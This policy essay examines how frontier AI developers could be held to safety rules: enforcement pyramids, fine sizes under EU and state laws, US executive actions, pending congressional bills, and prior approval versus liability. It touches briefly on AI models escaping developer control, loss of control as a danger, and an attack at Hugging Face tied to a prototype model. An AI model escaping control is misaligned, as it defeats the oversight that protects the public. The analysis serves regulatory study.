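Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, tested whether enforcement makes companies keep voluntary commitments. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act. Under the Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy, a company that found its own violation, reported it promptly and fixed it could avoid most or all of the usual punishment. Companies that used the policy also committed to policing themselves, and Short and Toffel examined which of them actually improved afterward.

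Plants were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitments without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can draw on companies' own wish to behave well but can't replace deterrence and enforcement.

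The second finding casts doubt on the idea that government should threaten companies until they make voluntary promises, because companies may sign under threat without changing what they do. But threats were not assigned at random, so the plants that volunteered unprompted may already have been better run. Either way, the results fit the pyramid quite well, because its officials visit, ask questions and check, and mostly keep severe sanctions in reserve.

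The finding about poor compliers may matter most for frontier AI. A single careless developer can do enormous harm, and on this evidence, careless developers are the least likely to change because of a promise. The finding about surveillance suggests that the White House accord's greatest weakness is the lack of a public inspector to check whether each of the six companies keeps its commitments.

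### What the fines amount to

The table compares the largest fines under the EU AI Act and the state laws on risk plans with the revenue of two companies, one at the states' $500 million threshold and one forty times larger.

| Law | Largest fine | Share of $500 million | Share of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| New York and Illinois, repeat violation | $3 million | 0.6% | 0.015% |
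| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | About 3% | 3% |

A company with revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million every 26 minutes. Its expected penalties, at two different chances of being caught and fined, are:

| Law | Caught 10% of the time | Caught 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| California | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| New York and Illinois, repeat violation | $300,000 | $1.5 million |
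| EU AI Act | $60 million | $300 million |

Suppose skipping a study lets this company launch a month early and earn an extra $50 million. As in the two-developer game, the expected penalty has to exceed that gain to deter the company. The state fines would not deter it even if it were certain to be caught. The largest European fine would deter it if the chance of being caught were above about 8%.

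These are maximum fines, and the European Commission must consider how serious a breach was and how long it lasted. If it imposed a tenth of the maximum, the company would need to expect to be caught 83% of the time for the fine to deter it. However, a court could count a long breach of an American law as several violations. Being caught also costs a company more than the fine, because customers may leave and a finding that the company broke its own safety plan would help anyone suing it.

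The July version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A single violation lasting 100 days could therefore lead to fines of up to $100 million. Both the federal attorney general and state attorneys general who opted in could enforce the act, which would make it harder for a developer to escape punishment by staying on good terms with one administration.

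### Enforcement so far

The most prominent American investigation of frontier developers relies on consumer protection law, which is much older than any AI statute. In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, CBS News reported. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

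The commission usually can't fine a company the first time it breaks a public promise. Instead it gets the company to accept an order governing its future conduct, and large fines follow if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted such an order on privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. This works like a small pyramid, but it is slow. The seven years between Facebook's order and its fine is longer than most of today's frontier developers have been selling AI models.

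California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the break-in at Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state calls the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, probably didn't even require OpenAI to report the incident. The suit may therefore show whether a developer can be liable for careless testing that the law doesn't cover, though a court may take years to decide.

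The EU's AI Office comes closest to having Ayres and Braithwaite's whole pyramid. Under the AI Act, it can:

- open a "structured dialogue" with a developer before making any formal demand;
- require documents and information;
- examine a model itself, if necessary with access to its source code;
- tell the developer to reduce a risk, or accept binding commitments to do so;
- restrict a model's sale, or order the developer to withdraw or recall it.

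The Commission can also fine a developer for giving false information or refusing access to a model, even if the model turns out to be safe. This matters because hiding a bad test result is often easier than fixing the problem. The office used one of the lower enforcement steps when it demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic in October. Nobody knows yet whether it would use the top step against an American company, a move Washington would probably treat as a trade dispute.

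### The executive order and the withdrawn models

Officials can impose all of these sanctions only after a developer acts. Under prior approval, the developer needs their consent first. The United States has no law that requires this for AI models, but in the summer of 2026 its government came close to requiring it anyway.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, asks companies to let the government test their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. It also calls for a clearinghouse where agencies can review and share information about software vulnerabilities, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency decide which models the reviews cover. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews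 for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the administration considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the initial release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the order expressly states that it does not create one.

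Export controls let the government require permission before sensitive technology reaches foreigners, which gives it great power over a product that companies sell worldwide on the internet. The 2018 law behind these controls exempts officials' decisions from most of the usual rules on public consultation and court review. A developer that has watched a rival lose its best products for 19 days has good reason to ask for the government's consent before launching, even if the order calls review voluntary.

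OpenAI's response is what Ayres and Braithwaite would predict. Officials used the most severe sanction on one company, and a polite request was then enough for another. But the other steps of the pyramid were missing, and no published rules specified which result would bar a developer from selling a model.

In August, five Democratic senators complained of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards (Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026)). The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, doubts that the agencies can do the job after what it calls their "evisceration and politicization". Others worry that the testers are too close to the companies. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* notes that the Commerce Department's testing centre describes itself as industry's main point of contact, not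 as an independent evaluator.

### What happens if officials do nothing

Giving regulators the power to block models differs from requiring companies to get approval in what happens when the regulator does nothing. The company can release its model if the regulator only has the power to block it, but not if the company needs approval first.

Drug regulation shows how much this can matter. Under American law in 1960, a company could sell a new drug if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) didn't object within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, was uneasy about the evidence for the sedative thalidomide but couldn't prove it was dangerous. She kept it off the market by repeatedly declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. In other countries, the drug caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children. Congress changed the rule in 1962, and companies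 have since had to wait for the FDA's approval before selling a new drug.

### The bills in Congress

Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), introduced in July, would make only the testing mandatory. The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes the bill as part of a package that would create the first federal mandate for access to frontier models before release. Warner argues that the country can't rely on "the goodwill of some of these tech CEOs" (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026).

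The bill would give the NSA access to a model and its weights at least 21 days before release (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026, bill text). The agency could then offer security guidance, which the developer would be free to ignore. A developer that skipped the review would owe at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed on sale without the guidance.

A company could escape the fine, though, by withdrawing the model and granting access within seven days of a warning. It could launch without the review, sell the model until a warning arrived and then withdraw it without legal penalty. This would also suit a developer that only wanted to beat a rival's announcement. A developer couldn't escape the fine this way for an open-weight model, because it can't withdraw one.

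Three newer bills go further. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, compares them. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service). The SAFE AI Act is still a draft, written by two Democrats and a Republican in the House. Congresswoman Lori Trahan has revised her FRONTIER Act.

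| Bill | Who tests the model | Who can stop a release | What happens to state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner's bill | The NSA | Nobody, on the strength of a bad test result | The access rules don't mention them |
| FRONTIER, revised | Independent verification organisations | The federal government | Stronger state laws survive |
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary | Stronger state laws survive |
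| MONITOR | Independent verification organisations | The federal government, whose approval every advanced model needs | Stronger state laws survive |

MONITOR is the only bill that Hashim and colleagues describe as a full licensing regime, and they see it as formalising the administration's current approach. FRONTIER sets no binding federal safety standards. In its July version, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a developer's work by emergency order after consulting a new office. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the bill for defining this office so thinly. The office would also have to license the verification organisations, review the incident reports and decide which developers the law covers.

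SAFE AI would have government test models before companies use them internally as well as before they release them, so it would cover a model like the prototype involved in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would also make developers liable when their models do unintended things to third parties. The testing centre could limit how fast a company's models improve, or require human oversight of its research, which would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research.

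OpenAI's June blueprint starts from the same concern. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls AI that speeds up its own development the blueprint's "spine". But the public centre OpenAI proposed could not have stopped a release, let alone slowed research.

Most of SAFE AI would take effect only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halts almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues object to the delay because AI advances so quickly. The delay is also worrying because the secretary could stop a model before the regulator had written most of the standards that define an acceptable one. Anthropic faced the same situation in June, though the legal basis was less clear then.

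A separate bipartisan bill would cover only emergencies. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain situations. This is the top of the pyramid without the levels below it. Such an order could limit the damage from a model that had escaped its developer's control, but it would not make the developer test the model properly beforehand.

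None of these bills has passed. SAFE AI has one Republican sponsor, and although Democrats take control of Congress in January, Trump could veto whatever they pass.

### Whether state laws survive

Until recently, it seemed that Congress would pass a federal AI law only if it overrode state ones. A House draft in June would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). As late as September, Senate negotiators combined a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

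Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called another proposal, the Great American AI Act, the best federal framework so far but judged it harmful on balance because it would override state laws. In September, ARI and its allies asked the Senate for a federal minimum that states could exceed. The sponsors of SAFE AI have adopted that position. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls their bill "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

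Keeping state laws matters more if the federal regulator has a lot of discretion. An administration that likes a developer can decline to block its models or investigate it, but a state attorney general can still sue under state law. The drawback is that states may impose different requirements. Separate reporting forms for ten states would be a nuisance, but a large state that required its own approval before release could delay a model nationwide, because few developers would give up that state's customers or build a separate version for them.

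### The case for prior approval

Fines work badly for irreversible harms. If a model helps someone release a dangerous virus, a penalty two years later can't reverse the deaths. Revoking a developer's licence doesn't recall an open-weight model either. An agency that moves up the enforcement pyramid also needs time and several encounters with the same company, and with frontier AI the first encounter may involve a catastrophe.

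In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compares making companies pay for the harm they cause with imposing safety rules in advance. Liability works better when companies know much more about the risk than regulators do, and it costs less to run because officials get involved only when something goes wrong. Rules in advance work better when a company couldn't pay for all the harm it might do, or might never be sued for it.

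Suppose a developer worth $100 billion wants to release a model with a 0.1% chance of causing $2 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $2 billion, but the developer can't lose more than its $100 billion, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. If releasing the model now earns $500 million more than waiting for better safeguards, the developer will release it. A larger fine for the harm can't change this, because the company would already be bankrupt. A fine for skipping a required test can, because officials can impose it before anyone is hurt, but it helps only if the law requires the right test.

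Amodei made the best-known version of this case in June. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models with cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential but can kill many people if companies design them badly. He would model the rules on those of agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A qualified third party would test each model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Government could then block or reverse the model's release. He thinks stricter measures may become necessary if models come to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

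His examples are regulated in different ways. An aircraft design needs the FAA's certificate before an airline can fly passengers in it, and a drug needs approval before a company can sell it. But American carmakers certify for themselves that a new car meets federal safety standards, and the government tests some cars later and can order a recall. Warner makes the same comparison with cars, which supports self-certification backed by a strong enforcer at least as well as it supports approval. Self-certification makes sense for cars because a fault usually shows up in a few accidents before it can kill thousands. Whether frontier AI should be regulated like cars or like aircraft therefore depends on whether its first serious failure is likely to be small.

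### The case against it

Amodei also gives the main counterargument, that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs well. He attributes this point to the economist Friedrich Hayek. Anthropic had the same problem with its own voluntary policy. He writes that with a fixed list of requirements, 95% of the effort can go to those that turn out to matter little, while the list may miss some of the biggest risks.

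A regulator's ignorance does more harm under prior approval than under a planning duty, because each mistake directly stops or permits a release. Suppose developers submit 100 models, two of which are dangerous, and the regulator's tests catch a dangerous model 90% of the time but wrongly fail 10% of the safe ones. On average, officials would block about 12 models, fewer than two of them dangerous.

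That could still be worthwhile. If each dangerous model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, stopping 1.8 of them prevents $1.8 billion of expected harm. If each wrongly blocked model costs the public $100 million in lost benefits, the mistakes cost $980 million. But if the tests catch only half of the dangerous models, the benefit falls to $1 billion, barely more than the cost of the mistakes. Nobody has reliable values for these numbers in AI. The calculation mainly shows that the case for approval depends on how good the tests are as well as how bad a disaster would be.

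Delay does harm even when the regulator reaches the right answer. An official who approves a deadly product faces hearings and headlines, while one who holds up a useful product for a year usually hears only from its maker, so officials tend to ask for one more study. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the flow of new medicines had fallen by more than half because of the drug law passed after thalidomide. Later researchers blamed part of the fall on other causes, since new drugs also became rarer in other countries. Amodei complains in the same essay that drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through regulators, and he wants the FDA to speed up. A similar wait would make most AI models obsolete, and he would presumably not accept it.

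People who trust neither the companies nor the government worry about political misuse. An official who can stop a release can also favour a friendly company, punish a critical one or demand that a model answer political questions in a certain way. Amodei wants the power limited to the four dangers he names, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The new bills would give it to the Commerce Department, which made Anthropic withdraw its models and whose secretary the president can dismiss.

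Published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal to a court would make misuse harder, but they would also give a developer with good lawyers more ways to keep a dangerous model on sale. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and could make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. If so, Anthropic was asking Congress for a bill that might weaken the power to block releases, even though its chief executive made the case for such a power.

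### Approval still depends on the company

A regulator that decides which models companies may release can still leave much of the safety work to them. The FAA certifies aircraft, but it has never had enough engineers to check every part, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. This arrangement coincided with decades of falling accident rates, but it also contributed to the failure in overseeing Boeing's 737 MAX. Boeing played down new flight-control software, the FAA left much of the assessment to the company, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

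Prior approval did not prevent the 737 MAX crashes. Much of what went wrong happened inside the company before officials certified the plane. An AI regulator would face the same danger. It might have a few weeks to examine a model that the developer had studied for months, and it would learn about many of the model's weaknesses only if someone at the company looked for them and reported them honestly. Risk plans, protected whistleblowers and audits would therefore still be necessary under MONITOR or SAFE AI, because whoever decides on a release needs evidence that is likely to come only from these sources.

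SAFE AI's resident evaluators would reduce this dependence, since they would watch a model's development instead of receiving a file at the end. But they could become too sympathetic to the people they worked beside every day. Rotating them between companies would help, though each would then know less about any one developer's systems.

Approval can make a company less careful if it treats the certificate as proof that it has done enough. The law sometimes encourages this. In 2008, the US Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that the FDA's prior approval of a medical device protects its maker from many lawsuits under state law. A developer with similar protection would have little reason to look for dangers that the official tests had missed. SAFE AI instead combines official tests with liability for what a model does later.

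Approval is easiest to justify for the narrow group of models where a single release could do irreversible harm and officials have a test that separates dangerous models from safe ones reasonably well. Biological weapons may come closest to meeting both conditions, because government has classified knowledge of which steps stop a novice. Loss of control could also do irreversible harm, but officials don't yet have a good enough test for it, so an agency asked to approve models on that ground would mostly be judging the developer's own argument that its model is safe. A planning duty suits risks that officials can't measure well, which include most risks from frontier models.
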